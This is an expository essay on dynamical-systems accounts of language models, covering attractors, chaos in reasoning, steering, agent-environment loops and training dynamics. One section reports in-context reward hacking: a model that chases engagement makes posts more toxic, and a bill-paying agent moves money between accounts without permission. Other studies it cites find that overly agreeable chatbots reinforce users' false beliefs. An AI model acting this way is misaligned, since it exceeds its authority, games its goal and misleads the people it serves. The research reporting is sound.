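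Other tasks that a model can easily reverse, such as translating a text back and forth, gave similar results. (In translation, a period of two is partly built in, since the language alternates. What the model adds is the return to nearly the same wording.)

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, also studied repeated paraphrasing but found that texts settle into one region instead of two. The findings are compatible because Tacheny compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Different wordings of the same meaning have similar embeddings, so a cycle in wording can look like a fixed point in meaning. When the same model repeatedly negated a text, no stable region appeared, even though negating a statement twice should roughly restore it. The behaviour therefore depends on the instruction as well as the network,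 because both are part of the transition rule. Tacheny defines an attractor as the centre of a run of similar texts, which does not require the text to return there after a disturbance.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), models passed texts along a chain, each rewriting the text it received. The researchers tracked four properties of the texts and found that toxicity was drawn toward particular values more strongly than length was. One property may have an attractor while the others vary freely, so a claim that a model "has an attractor" is incomplete unless it specifies which property was measured.

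### Models talking to themselves

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that conversations between copies of its model Claude Opus 4 tended to end in what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that more than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with a very small vocabulary.

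The writer Scott Alexander suggested that each copy slightly exaggerates the tendencies in the other's last message. Amplification alone would produce endless growth, so an attractor also needs something that limits the growth. The tanh unit with w = 2 does both, so a state of 0.01 at first roughly doubles with each step, then levels off at 0.96. If conversations work like this, a small change of tone early on should matter much more than the same change late in the conversation. An experimenter could test this by inserting the same neutral message at different turns.

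The similar endings of so many conversations are evidence of convergence, but they don't show that the copies would return to such an ending after being disturbed. To test that, someone would have to interrupt the exchange of symbols, change the subject and see whether the copies drift back.

Ko and Geiping looked for end states in a wider range of models. Two copies of a model debated one of 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, and the researchers turned each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers. They subtracted each topic's average to keep differences between topics from dominating. The conversations started in a shared region but gradually moved to regions that differed from model to model. The pattern persisted when both copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and selected debates ended in similar regions when repeated with three random seeds.

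One of their measures gives less support than they claim. For model A, it divides the average squared distance between A's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, B, by the spread W(A) of A's own endpoints. They treat values above 1 as a sign of separation, and all the models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But the measure always equals

1 + W(B)/W(A) + D²/W(A),

where D is the distance between the two centres. It can never be below 1, and two groups with the same centre and the same spread would score 2. The gradual separation of the trajectories is better evidence, though each model's usual writing style could account for some of it.

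The debates are also evidence against simple amplification. When the copies had neutral roles, their opinions settled at levels typical of the model instead of becoming more extreme. So whatever draws a conversation toward a certain style doesn't necessarily affect its opinions in the same way.

Ko and Geiping paired different models in conversation, which disturbs each model continuously, but they did not remove the disturbance to see whether the conversation recovered. On average, Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way from its usual endpoint toward its partner's, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. A model that a partner shifts easily might still return quickly once the disturbance ends. Replacing the partner with a copy of the model halfway through the conversation would test this.

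For the LessWrong post *Mapping LLM attractor states*, Bricknell (2026) gave 1,000 long conversations to DeepSeek-V3 and, after each one, asked the model to describe the part of itself that felt "most alive". The answers formed five clusters. A simple classifier could partly predict the cluster from the conversation, with a kappa score of 0.505, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

But the model gave only one answer per conversation, so there was no trajectory that could converge on a state or return to it. The result is a mapping from conversations to kinds of answer, which is what a function approximator provides. Groups of similar outputs don't establish attractors, since a thermometer carried between five rooms will also give five clusters of readings. A commenter also suspected that the unusual question produced the clusters, and proposed asking a very different one to see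 whether they remained.

### Do small differences grow into different texts?

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for chaos in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They always picked the most probable token, so the process was not random. They slightly changed the numbers that represent the prompt inside the network, then compared the resulting texts and internal activity with those from the original prompt.

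In about 90% of the pairs, both runs at first produced identical tokens, and the difference in their internal activity sometimes shrank. Then one run picked a different token, which became part of its context, and the two texts quickly diverged. Exponential curves fitted the growing difference between the runs poorly, and Jaca and colleagues could not reliably estimate a Lyapunov exponent for the process as a whole.

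This is clear evidence of sensitivity, but it may not be chaos. Suppose the altered prompt makes a small, roughly constant difference to each token's score. The text stays the same until the two best tokens are almost tied, when the difference can change which one is chosen. We can distinguish this from chaos by halving the original change. If differences grow exponentially at rate λ, the first different token should appear a fixed ln 2/λ tokens later, or about seven for λ = 0.1. If the difference instead stays roughly constant, the average number of tokens before the texts diverge should roughly double, for instance from 100 to 200.

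The measurements so far seem to favour near-ties. Jaca and colleagues also limited how many recent tokens the model could attend to. The texts diverged almost at once with very small windows and after a delay with large ones. With intermediate windows they never diverged, because the altered prompt left the window while the generated tokens were still identical. If the difference had been growing within the generated text, losing access to the prompt should have mattered less. The experiment does show that attention carries the disturbance from the prompt to later tokens.

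The researchers also used the Jacobian of each part of a layer to measure what that part does to small disturbances. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector.

| Part of the layer | Effect on small disturbances |
|---|---|
| Attention | can enlarge them in every layer (spectral norm above 1), and more so in longer texts |
| Feed-forward network | can enlarge them in every layer, and enlarges them on average in all but the first few |
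| Normalisation | removes the part that points along the vector and divides the rest by the vector's size |

The residual connection carries the original disturbance past each part. Across all 28 layers, disturbances grew quickly at first, stayed about the same size through the middle and shrank near the end. Measurements of the individual parts were similar in a second model, Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

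A spectral norm above 1 shows only that applying a rule once can enlarge a disturbance in some direction. For example, the rule that turns (a, b) into (0.5a + 10b, 0.5b) stretches the disturbance (0, 1) about tenfold in one step, but after ten steps the disturbance is down to about 0.2, and it continues to fade. Growth across layers also happens within the computation of a single token rather than from one token to the next, and the choice of a token can erase it completely if both runs choose the same one. An earlier paper, *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025), reports sensitivity to initial conditions after suppressing neurons with low activity, but that changes the transition rule, not just the starting state.

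Jaca and colleagues also report that the trajectories of last-layer activity seem to occupy far fewer dimensions than the 1,536 available, as they would on a chaotic attractor. But slowly varying random series can also appear low-dimensional in this kind of calculation, so this is only weak evidence of chaos.

Sensitivity matters in practice even without chaos. Jaca and colleagues cite work showing that rounding errors, which depend on how a processor groups its calculations, can lead to different outputs from the same prompt. Whether that is harmful depends on what differs, since two solutions to a mathematics problem may have almost no sentences in common and still reach the same answer. The example prompts in *Chaos in reason* ask for essays on topics such as interstellar propulsion, so they can't show whether small disturbances change the conclusions of a chain of reasoning.

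### Does the complexity lie in the rule or in the trajectory?

The 2022 essay "Simulators", by a writer known as janus, compares a language model to a law of physics. In this comparison, the model is a rule for how text develops, and the characters and conversations in the text develop under that rule. On this view, it is a mistake to attribute a simulated character's wants to the model. The same rule can produce a helpful assistant or a villain in a story, depending on the starting text, just as a planet and a comet follow the same law of gravity.

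Later posts on LessWrong developed the comparison under the name "semiotic physics" and proposed studying generated text with tools such as Lyapunov exponents. One commenter objected that physicists usually start from simple rules and ask how they produce complicated behaviour, whereas a language model's rule is already extremely complicated and the text it produces may not be much more so. The commenter argued that we should try to understand the network itself rather than treat it as a black box and observe its trajectories.

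This is a strong objection to studying trajectories alone. The Lorenz system has three short equations, so almost everything surprising about it comes from running them. A language model can translate a sentence or recognise a joke mainly because of what its billions of weights do during each pass, and calling the result a trajectory explains neither ability. The commenter expected the dynamics to be simpler in terms of meaning than tokens. The paraphrasing results fit that expectation, because an alternating sequence of wordings became a single stable region in Tacheny's measurements.

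The commenter also acknowledged that the balance might shift if models came to rely more on long written reasoning, as they since have. A 32-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning makes 10,000 passes through its layers, or 320,000 layer applications in total, and later passes can use results written in earlier ones. More of the computation now depends on how the passes combine.

Whether a model recovers from errors matters most over many steps. Suppose a chain of reasoning has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step and can never recover. The chance that it is still on track is 37% after 1,000 steps, but only about 0.005% after 10,000. If it instead has a 5% chance of recovering at each step after it has gone wrong, it will be on track about 98% of the time in the long run. A test of single steps from correct starting texts would not distinguish these two cases, because the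 chance of making an error is the same in both.

Long reasoning therefore weakens the objection without removing it. We can predict how reliable a long chain will be from the recovery rate, but we would have to look inside the network to learn how the model detects its mistakes. In principle, we could also derive the recovery rate from a function that covers incorrect intermediate texts as well as correct ones. The dynamical description gives us a reason to test those texts and a way to calculate what follows over thousands of steps.

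### Is a mode harder to leave than to enter?

Matthew Kelly (2026), in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, proposes a way to test whether a model's modes of behaviour, such as refusing requests or writing formally, are attractors. The test uses steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model generates text. A separate classifier, trained on the model's internal activity, estimates how strongly the model is in a given mode. One then finds the smallest steering vector that pushes the model into the mode and the smallest that pushes it out, and calculates

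A = R_out / R_in,

where R_out and R_in are the lengths of the two vectors. If it takes a vector of length 2 to make a model write formally and one of length 6 to make it stop, A is 3.

No one has yet carried out this test. Kelly presents it as a proposal and reports no measurements. Its value would lie in separating four explanations of why a model stays in a mode:

| Explanation | Is leaving harder than entering? | How does the model leave? |
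|---|---|---|
| The text so far makes similar text more likely | No | Gradually |
| Training reinforced entering some modes more than leaving them | Only for those modes, such as refusal | Gradually |
| The mode keeps reinforcing itself through the text it produces | Yes | Gradually |
| The mode is an attractor | Yes, for many kinds of mode | Suddenly, once steering passes a threshold |

Kelly suggests starting with modes that safety training probably did not favour, such as wordiness. If those are also harder to leave than to enter, training becomes a less plausible explanation. The ordinary account of next-token probabilities implies a definite prediction about how hard a mode is to leave (see the table). This suggests Kelly is wrong to argue that questions about leaving a mode can't even be expressed in existing accounts of language models.

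The ratio A may not identify attractors, because a value near 1 would not rule them out. The tanh unit with w = 2 switches suddenly between its two attractors at sustained inputs of about 0.53 and −0.53. These inputs are equally strong, so A is 1. In a system with two attractors, entering one means leaving the other, so there is no general reason for leaving to be harder than entering. A sudden exit would be more informative than the ratio.

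Kelly regards path dependence as the strongest evidence. The test is to bring a model into the same behavioural state by two routes and check whether one makes the state harder to leave. But if the text in the window is identical in both cases and the network recomputes its activity from it, the probabilities of everything that follows are identical too. So if the route matters, either the texts differ or the network has kept activity from the earlier steering. In both cases the classifier has missed part of the state, which can happen with or without attractors.

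In a simpler version of the experiment, researchers would steer a model into a mode, stop steering, and delete the text it wrote while steered, along with any stored activity. This would return the token loop to its earlier state, so the mode should disappear. If they instead kept the text and made small edits to it, the mode might survive some edits and collapse after others. Measuring which edits it survives and how quickly it recovers would test directly for an attractor.

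## What does a description miss if it leaves out the environment?

When a language model writes a long chain of reasoning, almost everything it reads after the prompt is its own text, but in most other uses some of its input comes from outside. This input may be a user's reply, a program's error message or another model's answer, and it depends partly on what the model did before. Critics of the function-approximator description say it leaves out this coupling between the model and its environment. People who build simulated agents have developed the argument in the most detail, mostly with agents far simpler than a language model.

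### Two equations that need each other

Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, treats an agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems that are "jointly responsible" for the agent's behaviour. Jaeger (2020), in *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"*, writes the pair of equations like this:

dx_a/dt = f_a(x_a, O(x_e))

dx_e/dt = f_e(x_e, C(x_a))

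Here x_a is the agent's state and x_e is the environment's. O is what the agent observes of the environment, and C is what the agent does to it. For a cyclist, x_a would include the activity of the brain and muscles, and x_e would include the speed and lean of the bicycle. O would be what the cyclist sees and feels, and C would be the forces the cyclist applies to the handlebars and pedals.

We can't solve either equation alone, because each contains a quantity that the other supplies. The first gives the cyclist's response to any series of sensations, but the cyclist's steering helps determine which series occurs. Together, the two equations receive no outside input, so they form an autonomous system. Its starting state determines its trajectory, which is the whole ride. *The dynamics of perception and action* applies the same scheme to people who bounce a ball on a racquet or brake a vehicle,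 and treats stable ways of doing such tasks as attractors of the joint system.

### Two units that fade alone and grow together

Take two linear units, x and y, that each halve at every step when left alone. Now let each also receive 0.6 of the other:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.6y(t)

y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + 0.6x(t)

Adding the equations shows that the sum x + y is multiplied by 1.1 at every step, so it grows without limit. Subtracting them shows that the difference x − y is multiplied by −0.1, so the two units soon become almost equal. This is what happens if x starts at 1 and y at 0:

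| Step | x alone | x coupled | y coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 3.36 | 3.36 |
| 50 | almost 0 | 58.7 | 58.7 |

When tested by itself, x seems stable. If its input stays at 1, it settles at 1.2, and if it starts from rest, it can never exceed 1.2 times its largest input.

Whether x grows depends on y, even when the equation for x stays the same. Suppose x still receives 0.6 of y, but y receives a different share c of x. The eigenvalues of the pair are then 0.5 ± √(0.6c). If c is positive, the pair grows only when c is above about 0.42, so with c = 0.3 both units fade. If c is negative, the units oscillate. With c = −0.6, the oscillation has a cycle of about seven steps and fades, while with c below −1.25 it grows.

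### Replaying the inputs

Suppose we record y during the coupled run and feed the recording to a copy of x that starts from the same state. The copy does exactly what the original did, so a function from input histories to outputs describes x perfectly, even when x is part of the loop.

The two situations differ when something disturbs x. In the replay x seems to correct small errors, but in the loop they grow. If we add 0.1 to x at the start of the replay, the extra amount halves at every step, and only 0.0001 is left after ten steps. If we do the same in the loop, the change in x alters y, which alters x in turn, and after ten steps both units are 0.13 higher than they would have been.

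*A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies* makes a related distinction about how an agent's sensations change. When someone else induces the agent's movements, the changes depend only on its body and surroundings. When the agent responds to what it senses, they also depend on its internal activity.

### When an agent moves its own parameters

An environment can also change which attractors an agent has. In *Neurodynamics in the Sensorimotor Loop*, Pasemann (2017) starts with a network whose weights are fixed and whose sensor signals change slowly. The signals act as parameters, and their values determine the network's attractors and basins. For example, the single tanh unit with w = 2 loses one of its two attractors when a sustained input rises above 0.53 or falls below −0.53. In a closed loop, however, the network's actions help determine its sensor signals.

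Let this unit have an environment that slowly opposes it:

x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u(t))

u(t+1) = u(t) − 0.05x(t)

The unit settles at a fixed point if we hold u constant, and u doesn't change if we hold x at zero. But when x and u affect each other, they keep oscillating unless both start at exactly zero. While x is high, u falls until the high attractor vanishes and the unit drops to the low one. Then u rises until the unit jumps back. The unit switches about every 36 steps.

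Real sensor signals often change too fast for a network to reach an attractor. They also mix movements in the environment with the results of the network's own actions. Pasemann therefore warns that the states the network passes through are, in general, not a trajectory of any dynamical system.

### Agents with one neuron each

In *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013) looked for a case where coupling lets a controller do something it could never do alone. They simulated two round agents on an unlimited plane. Each agent makes a constant sound and has two sound sensors and two motors. Its task is to get close to the other agent from a random starting position. An evolutionary algorithm set the controllers' parameters by repeatedly selecting and mutating candidates.

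Each agent's controller began with three artificial neurons. Froese and colleagues removed one, let evolution adjust the rest, and then removed another. To their surprise, the agents could still find each other with one neuron each, by spiraling toward each other until they collided.

Such a neuron is a continuous system with one variable. Without a changing input it can't oscillate, because it would have to pass through the same state both rising and falling, and each state can lead in only one direction. A smooth continuous system needs at least three variables to be chaotic. In isolation, the neuron quickly settled at a fixed point, with a Lyapunov exponent of −0.414. When the agents interacted, its activity oscillated without quite repeating, and the exponent was 0.091, which indicates mild chaos. This activity also depended on the agents' bodies. When the researchers let the agents pass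 through each other, they came to rest with their centres in the same place, and both neurons settled at fixed points.

The evidence for the oscillation is stronger than the evidence for chaos. The exponent is small and comes from one neuron's activity in a single simulation. The theorem about smooth systems also does not strictly apply, because the collisions change the agents' velocities abruptly. Froese and colleagues did not search systematically for other solutions, and they don't expect every pair of one-neuron agents to behave this way.

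A lone neuron would also oscillate if it received an oscillating signal from outside. In this model, nobody supplies such a signal. Each agent's input varies because both agents move, partly in response to each other.

The study was meant to answer the philosophical objection that being coupled to something doesn't make it part of your mind. Froese and colleagues quote the view that this objection works only if the coupling is linear. Linearity seems to be the wrong criterion, because the growth of the two linear units is also a property of the pair. Whether the partner is part of the agent's mind may depend on how we define a mind, but we need the partner to explain the agent's behaviour either way.

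### A swing and a falling diamond

The threshold at which behaviour changes can belong to the pair too. Pak, Le Thien and Agostino (2025), in *Analysis of a Spatialized Brain-Body-Environment System*, start from an earlier model of a child on a swing. The child's nervous system is a single variable u, which responds to the speed v at which the body extends:

du/dt = φ(A tanh(ρv) − u)

The parameter A sets the strength of the response, while φ and ρ are constants. If we hold v constant, u settles at A tanh(ρv). A test of the controller alone would therefore show only that a larger A gives a stronger response. On the swing, a small A lets the motion die out, a larger one produces steady swinging, and a still larger one sends the swing over the top in chaotic motion. Pak and colleagues trace these changes to bifurcations of the whole system, whose equations also include gravity and friction.

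*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) explains such a loop by analyzing its parts. A simulated agent with seven distance sensors and 14 neurons moves left and right beneath falling objects. It evolved to catch circles and avoid diamonds, and its average score was 97% in 10,000 random trials. The agent scans each object by moving back and forth as it falls.

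Beer also tested the agent with objects held at a fixed height. At 75 units, the agent centred itself under a circle and moved away from a diamond. At 50, it did the reverse. The reversal rarely matters in normal trials, because the agent has usually centred a circle or avoided a diamond by the time the object gets that low. But someone who tested the agent only with objects held at 50 would wrongly conclude that it centres itself under diamonds and avoids circles.

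To explain the scanning, Beer calculated the speed at which the agent would eventually move for each possible position of an object. He then accounted for how the agent's movement changes the object's position relative to it, and for the lag in its neurons' responses. The lag makes the agent overshoot the middle of the object, turn back and overshoot again. When Beer shortened the lag, the agent became much worse at telling circles from diamonds.

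The analysis also explained why the agent mistakenly catches some shapes that are nearly diamonds. Their width makes it stop at its third crossing of the midline. Beer predicted that still wider objects would make it stop at the second crossing, and even wider ones at the first. The widest diamond used during evolution was about 42 units across. When he tested wider ones, the agent caught some between about 48 and 54 units, and its catches increased again from about 59. Both ranges were close to the predicted widths. A record of the agent's responses to the original objects would not have revealed that it catches these wider diamonds.

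This explanation relies on the parts as well as the whole. In *Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, Zednik (2011) argues that some dynamical explanations, including Beer's, resemble the mechanistic explanations that philosophers often contrast them with.

### Language models that receive feedback

A deployed language model can form the same kind of loop with its environment. The model's state is the text in its context window, and the environment's state might include a user's beliefs, the files on a computer or the contexts of other models.

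Alexander Pan and colleagues studied such loops in 2024. In one experiment, a language model repeatedly revised Twitter posts to make them more engaging. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic. In another, models used simulated software tools that returned error messages. For example, a model trying to pay a bill might learn from an error message that the account holds too little money, then transfer money from another account without permission. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking. As feedback accumulates, the model pursues its goal more effectively but also causes harmful side effects, even though its weights don't change.

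They argue that tests on a fixed set of prompts miss the worst of this behaviour. The fifth error message in a series is much harder to include in a test than a single message, because its content depends on what the model tried after the first four. The experiments used simulated settings and models that have since been replaced, so they show that the effect can happen but not how common it is today.

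The best measurements of feedback loops between people and AI systems cover only part of the loop. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2025) asked people whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad on average. The participants chose "sad" about 53% of the time, and an image classifier trained on their answers did so about 65% of the time. Other people who then saw the classifier's answers became more likely to choose "sad". However, the classifier wasn't a chatbot, and Glickman and Sharot did not repeatedly feed the new answers back into the loop.

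In experiments with about 1,600 people, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that participants who discussed a personal conflict with an overly agreeable chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. These preferences could in turn encourage companies to make chatbots more agreeable, but the experiments did not measure how companies responded.

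In a four-week trial with 981 participants, Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) found that people who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Because the participants chose how much to use it, heavy use might increase loneliness, loneliness might increase use, or both.

The most alarming claims have weaker support. Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues (2025) suggest that a chatbot and a vulnerable user can reinforce each other's beliefs until the user becomes delusional. The evidence from real users consists mainly of case reports, which can't show how often this happens or whether the person would have become ill anyway. Kartik Chandra and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model of simulated users, not patients, to show that a chatbot biased toward agreement can make even an ideally rational user confident in false beliefs.

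Researchers can run the whole loop when every participant is a language model. Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) had groups of models play a very artificial naming game. In each round, two models chose a name from a list and earned points if they chose the same one, and each remembered its recent rounds. The groups soon agreed on a shared name. The researchers measured how often each name won and found that some won more often than others, even when individual models showed no preference between them at the start. The groups' preference must therefore have come from how the models responded to the histories they created together.

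### The loop as a composition of functions

A defender of the function view can accept all of this. The language model's weights don't change during a conversation, so it computes the same function from the first message to the last. If we know that function and how the environment responds, we can combine the two to calculate what happens.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, write the loop in this way. An agent in state x takes the action r(x). The environment, in state y, responds according to a function e, which returns its new state y′ and a sensor input s. The agent then updates its own state with a function u. Together, these functions give a single rule:

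h(x, y) = (u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x))

For a chatbot, r produces the reply, e determines how the user's state changes and what the user types next, and u adds both messages to the context. (Modelling a real user would require probabilities, but Virgo and colleagues consider only deterministic systems.) The rule h is also the transition rule of a dynamical system, so the two descriptions of the loop match completely.

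The outcome still depends on the starting states of both the agent and its environment. A thermostat that has to keep a room between 19 and 25 °C might succeed from some combinations of its own state and the room's but fail from others. Virgo and colleagues therefore call an agent a good regulator if there is at least one set of joint states, all within the desired range, that the system never leaves once it is there. We can't check this from r and u alone, because e also helps determine the system's next state.

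So the function view can include the environment, but only by adding a second function that a test on fixed inputs does not measure. Such a test predicts what happens in the loop only if we know which inputs the loop will produce and the test covers them. We can calculate those inputs for the swing from the laws of mechanics, but we have no such equations for a user, and a simulated user may have small errors that change the prediction. In the example of the two linear units, suppose y receives 0.44 of x but we estimate 0.40. We would predict that any disturbance eventually dies out, when it actually grows by about 1.4% per step.

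## Does the history of training matter once the function is learned?

A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it talks with a user. Those weights come from training. Training is a dynamical system whose state is the weights θ and whose rule is θ → θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size and L is the training error, or loss. Many settings of the weights can fit the training data equally well, and which one training reaches depends only partly on the starting weights.

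### How step size and noise affect the result

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by a and then by b. If we train it on one example whose input and target are both 1, the loss is ½(1 − ab)². This is zero whenever ab = 1, for instance at (a, b) = (1, 1) or (2, 0.5). All these solutions compute the same function, which returns the input unchanged.

The loss rises more steeply around some solutions than others. Its curvature across the curve of solutions is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5). Near a solution with curvature h, each update multiplies a small displacement by 1 − ηh, so the displacement shrinks toward zero only if h is below 2/η. Chemnitz and colleagues give the same condition for networks with many weights, where h is the largest curvature in any direction.

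With a step size of η = 0.5, the curvature limit for stability is 4, so (2, 0.5) is unstable. If training starts nearby at (2.1, 0.5), the weights swing back and forth across the curve of solutions, drift toward its flatter part and settle at about (1.74, 0.57), where the curvature is 3.4. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20, and the same start leads to about (2.09, 0.48). The step size alone can therefore determine which zero-error solution training reaches.

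Large networks often end up near the limit, with a curvature of about 2/η, which researchers call the edge of stability. Chemnitz and colleagues think this may help explain why large steps tend to produce networks that do better on new data, since researchers have long associated flat solutions with good generalisation. The association can't hold in every case, because the flat and steep solutions of the two-weight network compute the same function.

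In practice, each update uses a small random batch of the training data, and this noise can rule out further solutions. Suppose a solution fits every example, but the loss on one batch doesn't depend on a certain weight, while the loss on another has a curvature of 6 in that weight. With a learning rate of η = 0.5, an update on the first batch leaves a displacement of the weight unchanged, and an update on the second multiplies it by −2. If every update used both batches, the average curvature would be 3 and the displacement would halve in size each time. If each update uses one batch at random, the displacement doubles in size about every second step. The Lyapunov exponent of training near this solution is then ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. Chemnitz and colleagues describe a proof that, under some technical conditions, a positive exponent makes a solution unstable.

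### If the weights are the same

Suppose two networks have the same architecture and the same weights, but one got its weights through months of training and the other's were copied from a file. They respond identically to the same inputs, so how they got their weights seems irrelevant.

This argument is sound and follows from the definition of a state. Anything in the past that affects what a system does next must have left a trace in its present state. The argument also holds for further training, as long as the new data are the same and the state includes the running averages that many training programs keep.

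But it requires equal weights, not just equal functions. Suppose we train the two-weight network to double its input, with η = 0.1. One update raises its output for an input of 1 to about 1.44 if it starts from (2, 0.5), but only to 1.21 if it starts from (1, 1). Similarly, the bred and trained skull networks draw the same picture but respond differently when someone changes a weight.

A network's training history still explains why it learned one solution and not another. It can also help predict the network's behavior, because nobody can yet read everything that matters from a large network's weights. Doctors ask about a patient's medical history for much the same reason, even though the effects of that history are already present in the body.

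### Generalising long after memorising

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. One network learned from half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little for 100,000 steps but was nearly perfect after almost a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

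Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied what happens during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113 and worked out the algorithm it had learned. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. It then gives every possible answer c the score

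cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is highest when c is the correct sum. With a single value of k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, barely less than the right one. The network therefore adds up waves for five values of k, which all peak together only at the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues then measured how much the network relied on these five waves throughout training. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

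| Epochs | Inside the network | Loss on training sums | Loss on other sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | it memorises the training sums | falls | stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | the circular algorithm gradually takes over | stays low | stays high |
| 9,400–14,000 | the memorised answers disappear | stays low | drops suddenly |

The main cause seems to be weight decay. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which favours the circular algorithm because that algorithm needs smaller weights. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise without weight decay or something similar. However, the run by Power and colleagues that took almost a million steps had no weight decay, so it isn't always necessary.

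The delay between fitting the training data and generalizing to new data isn't inevitable. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and removed it from networks trained on arithmetic. They attribute it to the overall size of the weights, since a network with large weights can fit the training data but do badly on new data.

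Nanda and colleagues' network would have had similar losses at epochs 2,000 and 9,000, although the new algorithm was nearly complete by epoch 9,000. The difference was already in the weights, so this is not a counterexample to the argument that history doesn't matter. But the measures that revealed it depend on the five values of k, which Nanda and colleagues knew only because they had analysed the finished network. They also say they can't predict when the sudden drop will happen. Their analysis by circuits and features explained the course of training only in retrospect.

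A run's history also helps explain which circuit the network ends up with. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the waves that emerge to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some parts of the random starting network have a head start. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can produce different circuits for the same task.

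### Measuring the room around a solution

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which offers a more general way to follow training. Its central measure, the local learning coefficient λ, describes how much room there is around a solution. The nearby weights whose loss exceeds the solution's by at most c occupy a volume that scales roughly as c^λ for small c.

If the loss is w² for a single weight w, the range of acceptable weights has a width of 2√c, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the bottom is flatter, the width is 2c^(1/4) and λ is ¼. Two weights that each need to be exactly right give a λ of 1. The two-weight network above has a λ of only ½ because one weight can compensate for the other. A low λ means that the weights can vary in many ways with little effect on the loss, and such solutions count as simpler in the theory.

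The theory predicts which solutions Bayesian inference would favour after n examples. Ignoring smaller terms, these are the ones with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n.

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, while another has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 50. Bayesian inference favours the simpler solution until n reaches about 49,000, and the more accurate one after that. Learning should therefore move in stages from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derives a similar prediction for agents that learn from rewards. However, gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and the idea that both favour the same solutions remains a hypothesis.

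Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters. They used its plateaus to divide training into five stages. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then common longer phrases. Over the next two stages it built an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Runs with different random starts had similar stages, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also found similar development across four runs. Hoogland and colleagues showed only that changes in the coefficient coincide with changes in the model, so the word "drives" in their title is too strong.

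In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) went further by changing the training data. In the same kind of small model, they identified tokens that promote the induction circuit. The circuit formed sooner when they gave these tokens more weight during training, and hardly formed when they ignored them.

Their other experiment used strings of brackets. Two rules fit all the training data. One accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The rules give different answers for strings such as "))((", which were not in the training data. Wang and Murfet trained 100 models on each of three datasets and measured the share of these strings that the models classified by the nesting rule.

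| Training data | Average share judged by nesting |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra strings that are nested except for two surplus closing brackets | 0.004 |
| With extra strings that have almost equal numbers of brackets | 0.497 |

Both rules reject all the added strings, so the right answers alone give no reason to expect these shifts. The theory predicted their direction, but its explanation was correct in only one case. The almost nested strings raised the coefficient of the nesting solutions, as intended. The almost equal strings should have raised the coefficient of the counting solutions, but they lowered the coefficients of both kinds of solution, and lowered that of the nesting solutions more.

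Changing a network's training history can change which rule it learns. But once it has learned one, anyone can find out which by testing it on the string "))((", without knowing how it was trained.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

It is harder to test what a network will learn next, because the test requires training it. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as badly as a linear network, or worse, even though the tasks were no harder.

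The networks had become worse at learning new things, which is different from forgetting old ones. In another experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of image, adding five at a time. Its earlier training helped at first, but by the end it was 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same images.

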